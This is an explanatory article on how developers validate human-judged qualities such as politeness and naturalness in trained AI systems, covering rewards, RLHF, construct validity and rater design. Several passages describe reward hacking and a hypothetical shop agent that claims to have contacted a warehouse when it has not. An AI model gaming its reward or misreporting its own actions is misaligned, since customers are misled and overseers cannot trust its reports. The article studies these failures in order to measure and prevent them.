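# How to validate humanlike, natural, polite and other human-judged qualities that a model is trained to produce

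## What it means to train a model for a quality that people judge

Developers train AI systems to have many *human-judged qualities*, which are properties for which people's judgments are the only available standard. For example, a synthetic voice should sound natural, a video game character should move as a person would, and a chatbot should be polite. Validating such a quality means gathering evidence that a trained system has it, by collecting ratings from people and determining how strongly those ratings support that conclusion.

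Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers' messages, and customers complain that it is curt. The shop's engineers train it to be polite. Then they show raters 100 replies from before the training and 100 from after, in mixed order, and ask how polite each one is on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rises from 3.2 to 4.1, and the engineers want to announce that the model is polite. Whether the ratings support that claim depends partly on what the raters took "polite" to mean and what the training changed in the replies, neither of which the averages show.

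### No answer key

If the engineers had trained the model to add instead, a short program could compare each answer with the correct sum, and the result would be the same whoever ran it.

Training a model to do sums and training it to be polite can both use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kind of output that gets higher rewards. The two differ in where the reward comes from. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open language model, describes two reward systems. Rule-based checkers score logic, code and instruction following. For tasks without a checkable answer, a second model compares each response with a fixed reference response, and its preference becomes the reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of written scoring criteria,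 describes a verification gap, in which the checkable rewards that work well in mathematics and coding do not extend to open-ended tasks.

One system can produce both kinds of result. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) describes agents trained to run to a target in a video game. Anyone can time an agent, and every agent in the comparison learned to reach the target in about 12 seconds. To find out whether an agent runs there *like a person*, the researchers had to show videos to people.

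### Where the reward comes from

Without an answer key, engineers get the reward for a human-judged quality in one of three ways, or from some mixture of them.

Designers can write the reward themselves by attaching points to *cues*, the observable features from which people infer a quality, such as smooth movement or the word "please". Earlier agents in the game that Milani and colleagues used had reached the target but didn't look human, because they swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved oddly slowly. The new reward subtracted 0.05 for each collision and 0.01 for each step that covered too little ground, and it penalized sudden camera turns. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) did the same with text, giving a chatbot 0.5 for using a question word and another 0.5 for a question mark, because asking questions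 is part of good listening. When the researchers noticed that the chatbot had also become more polite, they used cues to measure that too, counting phrases such as "please" and "no worries".

Cues such as the word "please" are easy to count but can be misinterpreted. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, collected politeness ratings for more than 10,000 requests from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. On a scale where the average request scored 0, Wikipedia requests with "please" in the middle ("Could you please say more") averaged 0.49, while those that opened with it ("Please do not remove warnings") averaged −0.30. An engineer who gave the shop's agent a point for every "please" would reward both uses equally.

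The engineers can instead learn the reward from people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game player, and asked which clip was better. To these choices they fitted a *reward model*, a model that predicts human judgments and then scores another model's outputs during training. It gives each clip a number r, and the fitting adjusts those numbers until they predict people's choices as well as possible under this rule:

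P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If two outputs have equal scores, people should be equally likely to choose either one. If A scores one point higher, they should choose it about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce outputs with a higher r. With about an hour of human comparisons, researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

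This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used it to train a chat assistant. Crowdworkers talked with the model, saw two possible responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful one. A reward model can also learn from ratings of single items. *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) trained a classifier on the Wikipedia and Stack Exchange ratings, then rewarded a dialogue model with the classifier's probability that a reply was polite, minus 0.5, so that replies classified as rude earned a negative reward. Human raters scored the trained model 3.50 out of 5 for politeness, compared with 3.11 for the base model.

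The remaining option is to have a language model score every reply, using a prompt in which the engineers describe what they mean by politeness. They don't have to collect human ratings first, though a careful developer will collect some to check the scorer. *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early step in this direction, keeping human labels for helpfulness and using AI feedback for harmlessness in training.

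*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a real customer-service agent, at the Chinese company ByteDance, that resembles the shop's agent. Part of its reward is a prompted model's grade for "dialogue quality", which includes empathy and natural expression. A 1 means mechanical or incoherent, and a 5 means highly human-like and engaging. Another part comes from a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that another language model writes for each question. One of these rubrics gives the agent credit for "affectionate forms of address" such as "Dear", and another for moderate use of emojis. The agent is therefore still rewarded for specific cues, even where no designer listed them.

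### When the score and the quality come apart

Each of these rewards is a stand-in for politeness, and training raises the reward by whatever means works. *Reward hacking* is raising the training score through flaws in the score, without gaining the intended quality. The shop's agent might learn to open every message with "Dear customer" and close it with two lines of thanks, while staying as unhelpful in between as before.

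Christiano and colleagues gave this danger as a reason not to write rewards by hand. Learned rewards have flaws too. Bai and colleagues trained models against a reward model fitted to half of their data, scored them with one fitted to the other half, and found that the two scores diverged late in training. Niu and Bansal suspected that one variant of their method, which gave worse replies, drives a model towards a few very generic and very polite responses.

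Even human raters can give a high score for the target quality to a system whose dialogue is poor. As a sanity check, Niu and Bansal also tested a system that could only choose among ten stock sentences, such as "thanks." and "no problem." On politeness alone, it ranked first of the six systems with an average rating of 3.66, although its lead over the best trained model was too small to be meaningful. For the quality of its dialogue, however, raters gave it 2.99, the lowest of the six.

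### One kind of judgment in three roles

When a model is trained to be polite, the same kind of human judgment can define politeness, supply the reward and grade the result. In arithmetic, by contrast, the definition of a correct sum exists before training and doesn't depend on the people who grade the answers.

Bai and colleagues did not try to define "helpful" or "harmless", and mostly let crowdworkers "interpret these concepts as they see fit". The crowdworkers' choices trained the reward model, and crowdworkers' preferences between the finished models produced the main scores. Developers still work this way. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), human judgments "define our target", and tone is one of nine attributes of a good conversation. The developers use the human labels to calibrate both the reward model and the *automatic judge* (any model that takes the place of human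 raters) that compares finished systems.

The politeness research involves a longer chain of judgments and models. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues *define* the politeness of a request as the average of five annotators' scores, after correcting for how each annotator uses the scale. Niu and Bansal trained a classifier on labels from those averages, used it to train a dialogue model, and had crowd raters grade the outcome. This process is not quite circular, because the graders were recruited separately and read film dialogue, whereas the original annotators had imagined each request as an email from a co-worker. If anything, the change of setting makes the higher ratings more convincing.

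Some circularity is unavoidable and is not a fault in itself. If people's judgments are the only standard for politeness, both training and evaluation must rely on them. The problem is errors that both share. Suppose the shop's raters are biased toward replies that say "Dear customer". The reward model learns this bias, the agent learns to write the phrase, and the same raters confirm that the agent has improved, so none of the measurements reveal the error.

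Gao and colleagues give a single prompt for rating dialogue quality, and the resulting score is both a training reward and a benchmark result. The proprietary model that does the grading is also the base of their best agent. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical study of language models as judges, points to growing evidence that such judges favor responses from their own model family. That favoritism is not obvious in Gao and colleagues' results, where the grading model itself scored 3.28 for dialogue quality before training, below the 3.61 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. After training it scored 4.03, but this gain is hard to interpret because the agent was trained on the same rating prompt used to test it.

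Developers can make evaluation more independent of training in several ways. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used a separate group of labelers who had produced none of the training data, to see whether the results held for people other than the trainers. This is only a partial remedy, because new labelers may share the original group's habits, especially if the same employer recruits and instructs them. Gao and colleagues compared their final agent with an earlier training stage in a blind human evaluation. They also ran a live trial that randomly assigned users to the existing system or the new agent. Users of the new agent more often marked their problem as resolved and less often ended up with a human employee. These outcomes were measured without the scoring prompt, but they don't show that the agent was polite, since an agent can solve a problem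 rudely.

### Reliable ratings that are not valid

Social scientists have measured qualities like these for decades, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought their vocabulary to computer science. A *construct* is the abstract property that a measurement is meant to capture, such as politeness, intelligence or teacher effectiveness. People can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from things they can observe.

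*Reliability* is how closely repeated measurements, or different raters, agree. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 in a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. The teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. *Construct validity* is how well a measurement captures the construct it is meant to capture. It is a matter of degree, and no single test can establish it.

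A measurement can be perfectly reliable without measuring the intended quality. For example, two of the shop's raters might read two replies and score their politeness by counting courtesy words. Each reply starts with one point and gains another for each "dear", "please" or "thank you", up to a total of five.

- "Dear customer, please read the returns policy before you write again. Thank you."
- "That was our mistake, and we are sorry. A new lamp is on its way to you today."

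Both raters give the first reply 4 and the second 1. They would give the same scores next month, and any statistic would show perfect agreement between them. But they are consistently measuring the number of courtesy words, and most customers would probably take the first reply as a scolding and prefer the second.

Jacobs and Wallach discuss a case with higher stakes. Models in the US healthcare system picked patients for extra support by predicting what their care would cost, on the assumption that cost reflects need. Costs are easy to record consistently, but Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs because they had different access to care. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

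A measurement of length or cost can be checked against a true figure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on measuring generative AI, that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally agreed labels to serve this purpose. Validity therefore has to be argued from several kinds of indirect evidence. It also has to be argued again in each new setting. A rating procedure that works for refund requests at the shop may fail on a bank's fraud line, where customers are frightened and a cheerful tone could irritate them.

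### The steps of a validation

The shop's engineers work in roughly this order. They write down what counts as polite before anyone rates a reply. They choose the raters, the question and the scale, measure how far the raters agree, and check whether they have enough raters and replies to trust the difference between 3.2 and 4.1. Claiming that customers cannot tell the agent from a human employee would require a separate test. Next they check that the ratings measure politeness rather than something else, such as the length of the reply. If an automatic judge is going to replace the raters, they check its ratings against people's. Then they look at whether the agent learned to be polite or only to show the signs of politeness, whether it stays polite with angry customers and unfamiliar requests, and what the training made worse. After that they can decide how strong a claim about the agent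 the evidence supports.

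## Defining the quality before anyone rates it

The shop's engineers asked raters how polite each reply was without defining "polite". One rater may have rewarded greetings and thanks, while another marked down any reply that told the customer to do something. The average of 4.1 blends their different ideas of politeness. To know what the score means, the engineers have to define politeness before the rating starts.

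### From a word to a number

Wallach and colleagues set out a framework for doing this, which they adapted from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. It has four levels:

- The *background concept* is everything people mean by a word.
- The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, chosen from among those meanings, together with the observable things that count towards it.
- A *measurement instrument* is whatever turns examples into scores, such as a question with a rating scale, a set of instructions for raters, or a trained classifier.
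- The *measurements* are the resulting scores.

At the shop, the background concept of politeness includes courtesy phrases, tact, deference, warmth and formality. These can conflict, since the formality one customer expects may seem cold to another. The engineers might define a polite reply as one that treats the customer as someone whose problem is real and whose time and choices matter.

Nobody can score a reply on that sentence alone. Wallach and colleagues connect a definition to observable things through *indicators*, which are variables that capture the most important of those things. The shop could use four, each answered yes or no:

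- **Recognition:** the reply refers to this customer's particular problem.
- **Choice:** anything the reply asks of the customer comes with a reason or leaves room to refuse. A reply that asks for nothing also gets a yes.
- **Fit:** the reply is about as formal as the customer's own message.
- **Blame:** the reply suggests that the customer is at fault or a nuisance.

The engineers also need a rule for combining the answers. Wallach and colleagues' main example measures text that demeans social groups by counting demeaning patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, and adding up the counts. Addition alone would work badly for politeness, because a warm greeting doesn't cancel out an insult. The shop could instead give one point each for recognition, choice and fit, but set the total to 0 if there is any blame.

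Under this rule, the reply that told a customer to "read the returns policy before you write again" scores 0. The reply that apologized and promised a new lamp scores 3 if the customer wrote in similarly plain language. Counting courtesy words gave the first reply a 4 and the second a 1.

The engineers deliberately left whether a reply solves the problem out of their definition of politeness, although customers may well find a useless answer rude. If usefulness counted, the engineers couldn't tell later whether the agent had become more polite at the expense of being useful.

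Next, the engineers build the instrument by deciding who will answer the four questions, writing instructions with borderline examples, and choosing how to combine several raters' answers. They then apply it to the 200 replies to produce the measurements, which describe only the kind of conversation they sampled.

Keeping the levels apart helps people see what they are disagreeing about. A customer-service manager might object that the lamp reply has no greeting and doesn't deserve full marks. This is a dispute about the definition, and the manager can join it without knowing statistics or machine learning. Wallach and colleagues give a similar example, in which people with disabilities might point out that a list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational". But if raters keep marking "please send a photo" as blame, the definition may be fine and the instructions unclear.

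According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go from the background concept to the instrument without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, relied on crowdworkers who had only a broad definition of a stereotype and had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as one. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a template for the missing definition, made of patterns with slots to fill in. One of the shop's patterns might be "asks the customer to do [action] because [reason]".

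### Two meanings of "natural"

Speech researchers have the same trouble with "natural", one of the qualities they most often ask listeners to rate. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, warn reviewers that the term is under-specified and that papers often report "naturalness" when the question listeners answered used different words.

In *What is Naturalness?*, Pandey, Le Maguer and Harte (2025) separate two meanings of naturalness. Human-likeness is how much a voice sounds like a person speaking, and appropriateness is how well it suits its use. A cartoon robot with a perfectly human voice might rate well on human-likeness but badly on appropriateness. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) summarizes a related proposal that treats naturalness as closeness to a typical human voice.

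A speaker with a strong foreign accent is entirely human but may sound far from what a listener expects, so speech can be natural in one of these senses and not in another. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), Onda, Fukayama and colleagues group appropriateness and closeness to a reference under "context conformity", meaning how well speech matches the expectations of a particular context. They had noticed that a popular automatic speech scorer gave lower naturalness scores to Japanese speakers of English with stronger accents, even though every recording was of a real person. They wanted to know whether human listeners do the same, and whether the wording of the question affects their ratings.

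They took 120 recordings of English sentences, 100 by Japanese learners and 20 by Americans, and removed the background noise. They kept one version of each recording as it was and made three more by running it separately through BigVGAN, EnCodec and WORLD, systems that take speech apart and rebuild it. Across the four versions, 480 samples in all, the accent stayed largely the same while the sound quality varied. They then recruited 320 listeners, half of them native speakers of English and half native speakers of Japanese. Each listener rated 48 samples from 1 to 5 under one of four wordings, which produced 15,360 ratings.

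The average ratings for the cleaned recordings, which no system had rebuilt, were:

| "Rate how … it sounds" | English listeners, American speech | English listeners, Japanese-accented speech | Japanese listeners, American speech | Japanese listeners, Japanese-accented speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural | 4.28 | 2.75 | 4.23 | 3.33 |
| human-like (natural as human speech) | 3.95 | 2.89 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
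| natural as native speech | 3.96 | 2.51 | 4.18 | 2.78 |
| natural as non-native speech | 3.96 | 2.91 | 3.54 | 3.10 |

Human listeners penalized accents too. Both groups rated Americans higher than non-native speakers under every wording of the question, even when asked how natural the speech sounded as *non-native* speech.

Asking how "human-like" speech was, instead of how "natural", narrowed the gap between ratings of American and accented speech from 1.53 points to 1.06 among English listeners and from 0.90 to 0.35 among Japanese listeners. For the English listeners, most of the change came from lower ratings for Americans, so ratings for accented speakers rose less than the narrower gap suggests. Differences between individual averages are also uncertain, since each average for American speech is based on only 20 recordings. But asking about human-likeness lowered the average for American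 speech in all eight combinations of listener group and speech version, and raised the average for accented speech in seven.

Japanese listeners rated Japanese-accented speech higher than English listeners did in every condition, and Onda and colleagues suggest that this is because they had more exposure to the accent. The average rank correlation between the ratings and the Japanese speakers' English proficiency was about 0.52 for both groups when they rated naturalness, but when they rated human-likeness it was 0.43 for English listeners and 0.33 for Japanese listeners.

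The systems' ranking stayed largely the same throughout. The cleaned recordings and BigVGAN generally came first, followed by EnCodec and then WORLD. A developer who only wants to know which system is better may therefore get the same answer from any of the four questions, although some make the differences harder to see. When Japanese listeners rated accented speech for human-likeness, the averages ranged from 3.65 for the cleaned recordings to 3.06 for WORLD. When they rated it as non-native speech, the averages ranged only from 3.10 to 2.97.

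Onda and colleagues conclude that human-likeness is the most suitable of the four criteria for accented synthetic speech, because it reduces the effect of accent and shows the clearest differences between systems. That is a good reason when comparing systems. A company making voices for a film set in Osaka might care more about whether the accent suits the character, and would need a definition based on context. The choice of criterion also affects training, since some developers use automatic naturalness scorers as rewards. If those scorers give accented speech lower scores, training could unintentionally push voices towards native accents.

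### Politeness as a set of strategies

For politeness, the engineers can borrow from a theory that linguists have used for decades. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in a 1987 book, described the strategies that speakers use when they have to say something that might bother the listener. There are four broad categories:

- *Positive politeness* builds rapport, for example through compliments or interest in the listener.
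- *Negative politeness* avoids imposing, through hedges, apologies and indirect requests such as "Would you mind sending a photo?"
- *Off-record* strategies only hint, so that the speaker can deny having meant anything by it.
- *Bald on-record* speech is direct, as in "Send a photo."

Two of the shop's indicators roughly follow this theory, with recognition as a kind of positive politeness and choice as a kind of negative politeness ("negative" here doesn't mean rude).

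*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) uses these categories to compare people with language models. In its scenarios, someone asks for an opinion on a poem, a cake or a presentation. The speaker's true opinion ranges from zero to three hearts, and the speaker either wants to be informative, kind or both, or has no stated goal. The models first chose from eight fixed answers. The larger models mostly chose as people do. For example, they preferred "It wasn't terrible" to "It was bad" when they had to be both informative and kind about poor work.

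Differences appeared when 156 people and three language models from 2024 wrote their own replies. Both changed their strategies as the opinion of the work improved, but people tended to drop negative politeness for good work, while the models kept using it. For a poem that deserved two hearts out of three, one person wrote that it had merit and was "pretty good". A model wrote that it liked most of the poem but saw "definitely room for improvement in a few places". Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners could take such hedged praise as more negative than the speaker intends.

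Yet when another 156 people chose between a human reply and a model's reply to the same scenario, they preferred the model's 66% of the time. The strategies appeared in similar proportions in preferred and rejected replies, so they did not explain the preference. A classifier trained on the texts told human replies from model replies with 83% accuracy, but it identified the preferred replies only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that some evaluators ignored the scenario and chose whatever sounded nicer. The evaluators also chose the reply they preferred, which might not be the one they would have called more polite.

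A developer who wants replies that people like could cite these results as evidence that the models beat human writers, but if the aim is politeness that works as it does between people, the results show a fault that needs fixing.

### Is the perception itself the target?

The engineers must now choose whether to aim for a perception, such as a voice that *sounds* natural, or for something that the perception is evidence for, such as considerate conduct or humanlike decisions. This choice affects every later step. Wallach and colleagues' framework allows both, since systematizing a concept requires explaining how it either causes observable things or is defined by them. If "natural" means that listeners find a voice natural, their ratings define the quality. But if "considerate" describes how an agent treats customers, that conduct is only one of the things that can cause customers' impressions.

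There is a good case for defining these qualities by perception alone. An audiobook publisher is selling the listeners' experience, and nothing beyond that experience would make the voice more or less natural to them. Politeness may also be less independent of people's judgments than it seems. Haugh (2024) argues in *(Im)politeness as object, (im)politeness as perspective* that it always involves an evaluation by someone. Linguists distinguish *first-order* politeness, how ordinary people understand and judge it, from *second-order* politeness, a category in a scholar's theory.

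Haugh studied recordings of Australian housemates who routinely swear at each other when asking for space on the couch, and doubts that this is real impoliteness. In another recording, one of them phones a friend and makes a textbook polite request to speak to him, using "would", "please" and his proper name. A housemate laughs and tells the caller to use the friend's nickname. A rater working from Brown and Levinson's list would probably rate the phone call as polite and the swearing as impolite, and would be wrong about both by the housemates' own standards.

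A claim about perception is also easier to defend. With enough suitable listeners, a developer can show that those listeners find a voice natural, without any theory of what goes on inside the model.

Raters' impressions alone may be a poor definition of the quality, because people can form them for reasons unrelated to what the developer wants. English listeners gave recordings of real Japanese speakers 2.89 out of 5 for human-likeness. If the target is perception, that rating is correct, and a developer could raise it by weakening the accent. If the target is resemblance to the way people actually speak, the listeners were wrong, because every speaker was a person. Such mistakes do more harm in training, because a model can raise its reward by exploiting them.

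One way to decide is to ask whether the developer would still stand by the claim if the raters later learned something the outputs could not reveal, such as how the system produced them or what it did afterwards.

Whether a model only has to seem human or has to make decisions like a human depends on what it is used for. If audiobook listeners learn that a narrator was synthetic, the publisher can still claim that the voice sounded natural to them, so perception was the right target. A game studio that uses an agent to find where players get lost needs humanlike decisions. If the agent turns out to read its position from map data that players never see, the studio can no longer use it for this purpose, however human it looks on video. The same discovery wouldn't matter if the studio only wanted a convincing background character.

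Suppose the shop's agent writes "I have asked the warehouse to look for your parcel" but has asked nobody. The customer found the message polite, and its wording still is, but the shop could hardly go on claiming that its agent is considerate. To make that claim, the engineers need to add a fifth indicator, which is whether the agent did what it said it had done. Raters can't judge this from the text, but the engineers can check it in the shop's records. Alternatively, they could keep the original four indicators and claim only that the agent's wording is polite.

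What a disagreement between raters means depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. If the target is perception, English and Japanese listeners can both be right, and a developer should report a separate result for each audience. If the target is something behind the perception, one group may be better placed to judge it. Onda and colleagues recommend listeners who know the accent, because such listeners seem better able to tell it apart from faults in the synthesis. That makes sense for finding faults in a system, but not for predicting how a voice will sound to customers who have never heard the accent.

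### What raters know but cannot put into words

Some researchers would object to writing a definition first. People often recognize quality without being able to list what it consists of, so a definition might leave out the best part of their judgment.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this from practicing lawyers. A language model produced work at three intended levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. The lawyers scored some of it against detailed rubrics, and in other cases chose which of two documents they preferred. Their preferences matched the intended order far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores, and took less than half the time. The advantage was smaller on a measure based on individual judgments, at 0.669 compared with 0.542. The result also depends on these particular rubrics and on the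 prompts used to create the three levels. Even so, the rubric scores didn't capture differences that the lawyers could see.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a written list of criteria can miss. They gathered 317 million existing judgments of 2.8 million texts, including votes, prizes and acceptances, and compared models that could use only explicit criteria with models that also learned directly from the texts. Explicit criteria could account for at least 85% of people's shared preferences in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. Models that gave more weight to written criteria captured less of the preferences that the criteria didn't cover. The study did not include politeness, and Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have proved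 that the unexplained preferences reflect intuitive knowledge. But Zhao and Hawkins could not explain their evaluators' preferences, which suggests that written criteria would miss part of politeness too.

These findings are evidence against using a checklist as the only instrument, but much weaker evidence against having a definition, because raters can apply a definition as a whole. Onda and colleagues replaced "natural" with "human-like (natural as human speech)", and listeners still judged by ear. The shop could likewise give raters its one-sentence definition, show them two replies, and ask which reply fits the definition better.

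Leaving the quality undefined also causes problems. Chen and colleagues point out that a single overall score hides the reasons behind it, and that judges who give such scores can be swayed by cues unrelated to meaning. If raters preferred the trained agent's replies because they were longer, their preference alone wouldn't show why.

Intuitive knowledge can also go into the definition. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) involves community members in turning their knowledge and experience into systematized concepts. The shop could do this on a small scale by showing customers pairs of replies that will not be in the final test, and asking which is more polite and why. If customers keep choosing replies that score low on the four indicators, the definition may be missing something, such as warmth, or the customers may be responding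 to something the engineers don't want to count, such as length. The engineers have to settle the definition before they see ratings of the 200 test replies, because afterwards they would be tempted to choose the one that makes the trained agent look best.

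## Choosing the raters, the question and the scale

Once the engineers have defined politeness, they need raters to apply the definition to real replies. They can ask raters to score each reply, choose the more polite of two replies, or fill in a questionnaire about the agent as a whole. The format and the choice of raters both limit what the engineers can claim.

### Single ratings

The engineers first tried the simplest format, in which a rater reads one reply and gives it a number. Speech researchers use a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) and call the average rating the *mean opinion score* (MOS). Comparing ten systems takes only ten sets of ratings, and the ratings seem to show how good each system is as well as which is better.

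But ratings depend heavily on what else the raters see or hear. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started from a test in which listeners had rated 187 sources of speech, most of them synthetic. They then ran new tests with only the best half, the best quarter and so on, down to the best 11. In the original test, no sample from those 11 received a 1. New listeners who heard only the best 11 gave many 1s, and the score of the worst source fell by 1.28 points. The cause is *range-equalizing bias*, people's tendency to use the whole scale whatever the quality of the samples. The drop was larger than the 0.9 points the shop's agent gained from training.

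However, the narrow test was better at separating good systems. It found 25 statistically significant differences between pairs of the best 11 systems, while the original test found 2. A developer comparing close competitors should therefore leave out much weaker systems, although the scores will then mean little on their own.

Cooper and colleagues warn reviewers that MOS values from separate tests are not comparable. Published scores for the speech system Tacotron 2 fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 3.01 in 2022, possibly because later studies played it alongside better systems. Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Stuck in the MOS pit*, surveyed speech papers from 2021 and 2022 and found that most did not report the scale's labels, its increments or the instructions to listeners, so readers often can't tell how a test worked.

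The shop's engineers can compare 3.2 with 4.1 because raters saw both sets of replies in one mixed session. A competitor's published 4.3 came from a different session, so the engineers can't compare it with their 4.1.

### Side-by-side choices

When raters choose between two replies, they don't need to share a scale. A strict rater and a lenient one can disagree about whether a reply deserves a 3 or a 4 and still pick the same reply as more polite.

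*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert and Kucherenko, 2021) compared pairwise choices with ratings, using videos of an animated character that gestures while speaking. Each of 100 crowdworkers judged pairs of videos, choosing the more human-like one and also rating each from 1 to 5. Averaged over 12 people, choices had a reliability of 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and ratings had 0.62. Agreement between individuals, corrected for chance, was weak, at 0.23 for choices and 0.14 for ratings. Both methods led to the same conclusions about which gesture models were better.

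Experts also agree more when they choose between items than when they rate them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each type of painting. On a measure where 1 means that all experts rank the paintings identically, their choices scored 0.795 and their ratings 0.697. Choices still scored higher when the researchers equalized the number of judgments, which had originally been 45,900 choices and 3,750 ratings.

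Even with this advantage, similar systems are hard to compare. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of long answers written by AI systems, found that people agreed less about their preferences when the systems were similar in quality. Some experts' preferences also fitted poorly with the scores they had given on separate criteria, so preferences and scores may measure somewhat different things.

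Pairwise comparison is also limited by the number of pairs. Comparing every system with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 pairings for n systems, which is 3 for three systems but 45 for ten. Wolfert and Kucherenko recommend using ratings instead when there are more than three systems. Alternatively, researchers can show raters only some of the pairs and estimate the rest with the kind of formula used to train reward models on people's choices.

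A preference for A over B does not show that A has the quality being tested. Suppose the old agent writes "Read the returns policy, as we have already told you" and the new one writes "Read the returns policy." Nearly every customer might choose the new reply even though it is still curt. Wolfert and Kucherenko point out that a large preference for one system can mean only that it is poor and the other is very poor.

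Developers can avoid this problem by collecting both choices and ratings. Zhao and colleagues ranked the paintings by the experts' choices, and used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to place that ranking on the 1-to-5 scale. The shop can use a simpler method, with choices to check whether training helped and ratings to check whether the result is good enough.

### Questionnaires

A questionnaire has several questions about each construct, and averaging the answers reduces the effect of any one oddly worded question. It is too long to repeat for hundreds of single replies, but it works well after a whole conversation with an agent. It can also reveal side effects, such as an agent becoming more likeable but less trusted.

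Researchers who study chatbots, virtual characters and social robots have often written a new questionnaire for each study. *The 19 Unifying Questionnaire Constructs of Artificial Social Agents* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2020) counted 89 questionnaires in 81 studies, which together measured 189 constructs. Many of the constructs, such as "friendship", "feeling of closeness" and "perceived rapport", looked like different names for much the same thing.

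Sorting 189 constructs at once was too hard, so 49 researchers first assigned them to broad categories, such as the agent's social traits or the quality of the interaction. Then 23 researchers grouped similar constructs within each category. The resulting 19 constructs, which include trust, likeability, attentiveness and believability, cover more than 80% of the original ones.

Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)*, describe how more than 100 researchers helped to turn these constructs into a tested instrument:

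1. Eight experts wrote 431 statements, such as "I can rely on [the agent]", for people to agree or disagree with on a scale from −3 to 3.
2. Twenty experts checked whether the statements matched their constructs. They saw a definition with four statements, two written for that construct and two for another, and had to pick the right two. This helped to cut the list to 207.
3. A group of 192 crowdworkers used the statements to rate a robot in a video. The researchers dropped statements that gave different results in the first and third person, or that tracked another construct too closely, which left 131.
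4. Another 532 crowdworkers each rated one of 14 agents. The researchers tested whether statements about the same construct rose and fell together, and separately from the rest, and kept 90.
5. They repeated the analysis with 534 new people and 15 new agents, because a questionnaire will naturally fit the data used to choose its questions. The structure held up.

The 90-statement version has a 24-statement short form, and scores on the two have an average correlation of 0.81. Fitrianie and colleagues recommend the long version for the constructs a study is about and the short one for the rest. They also published scores for 29 agents so that developers can compare a new agent with them. The toy Furby, for example, scored higher on usability than at least 80% of them.

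The evidence for validity is stronger for some constructs than for others. Three experts' predictions of how people would rate the agents had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual ratings for human-like appearance but only 0.10 for coherence. The crowdworkers watched 30-second videos of other people's interactions, so these studies provide less evidence about people who use an agent themselves. Since politeness is not one of the 19 constructs, the shop would have to write and test its own statements for it.

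### Who should rate

Experts tend to be consistent; in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), they agreed with one another more than crowdworkers did. But they may not react as users do. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020), an expert gave low ratings to 56% of a set of chatbot conversations, while the users who took part in them gave low ratings to 40%. Experts are a good choice for applying a definition, such as deciding whether a reply blames the customer, but a riskier one for predicting how customers will react.

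Crowdworkers are easy to recruit in large numbers, but some don't pay attention. Wolfert and Kucherenko recruited 130 people, and 30 of them failed the attention checks. Crowdworkers may also differ from the intended users. Cooper and colleagues advise that if a synthetic voice is for language learners, language learners should rate it. Likewise, the shop's raters should be its customers, including those who write to it in a second language.

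Even a customer who reads someone else's conversation is an outsider to it. *Online vs Offline* (2024) found that outsiders' ratings of chatbots designed to be empathetic did not match those of the people who had chatted with them. Outsiders may still be able to rank systems, because averaging over many conversations may cancel out their mistakes about individual ones. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) cites an earlier study of 15 chatbots in which average ratings from users and from Amazon employees had a correlation of 0.93.

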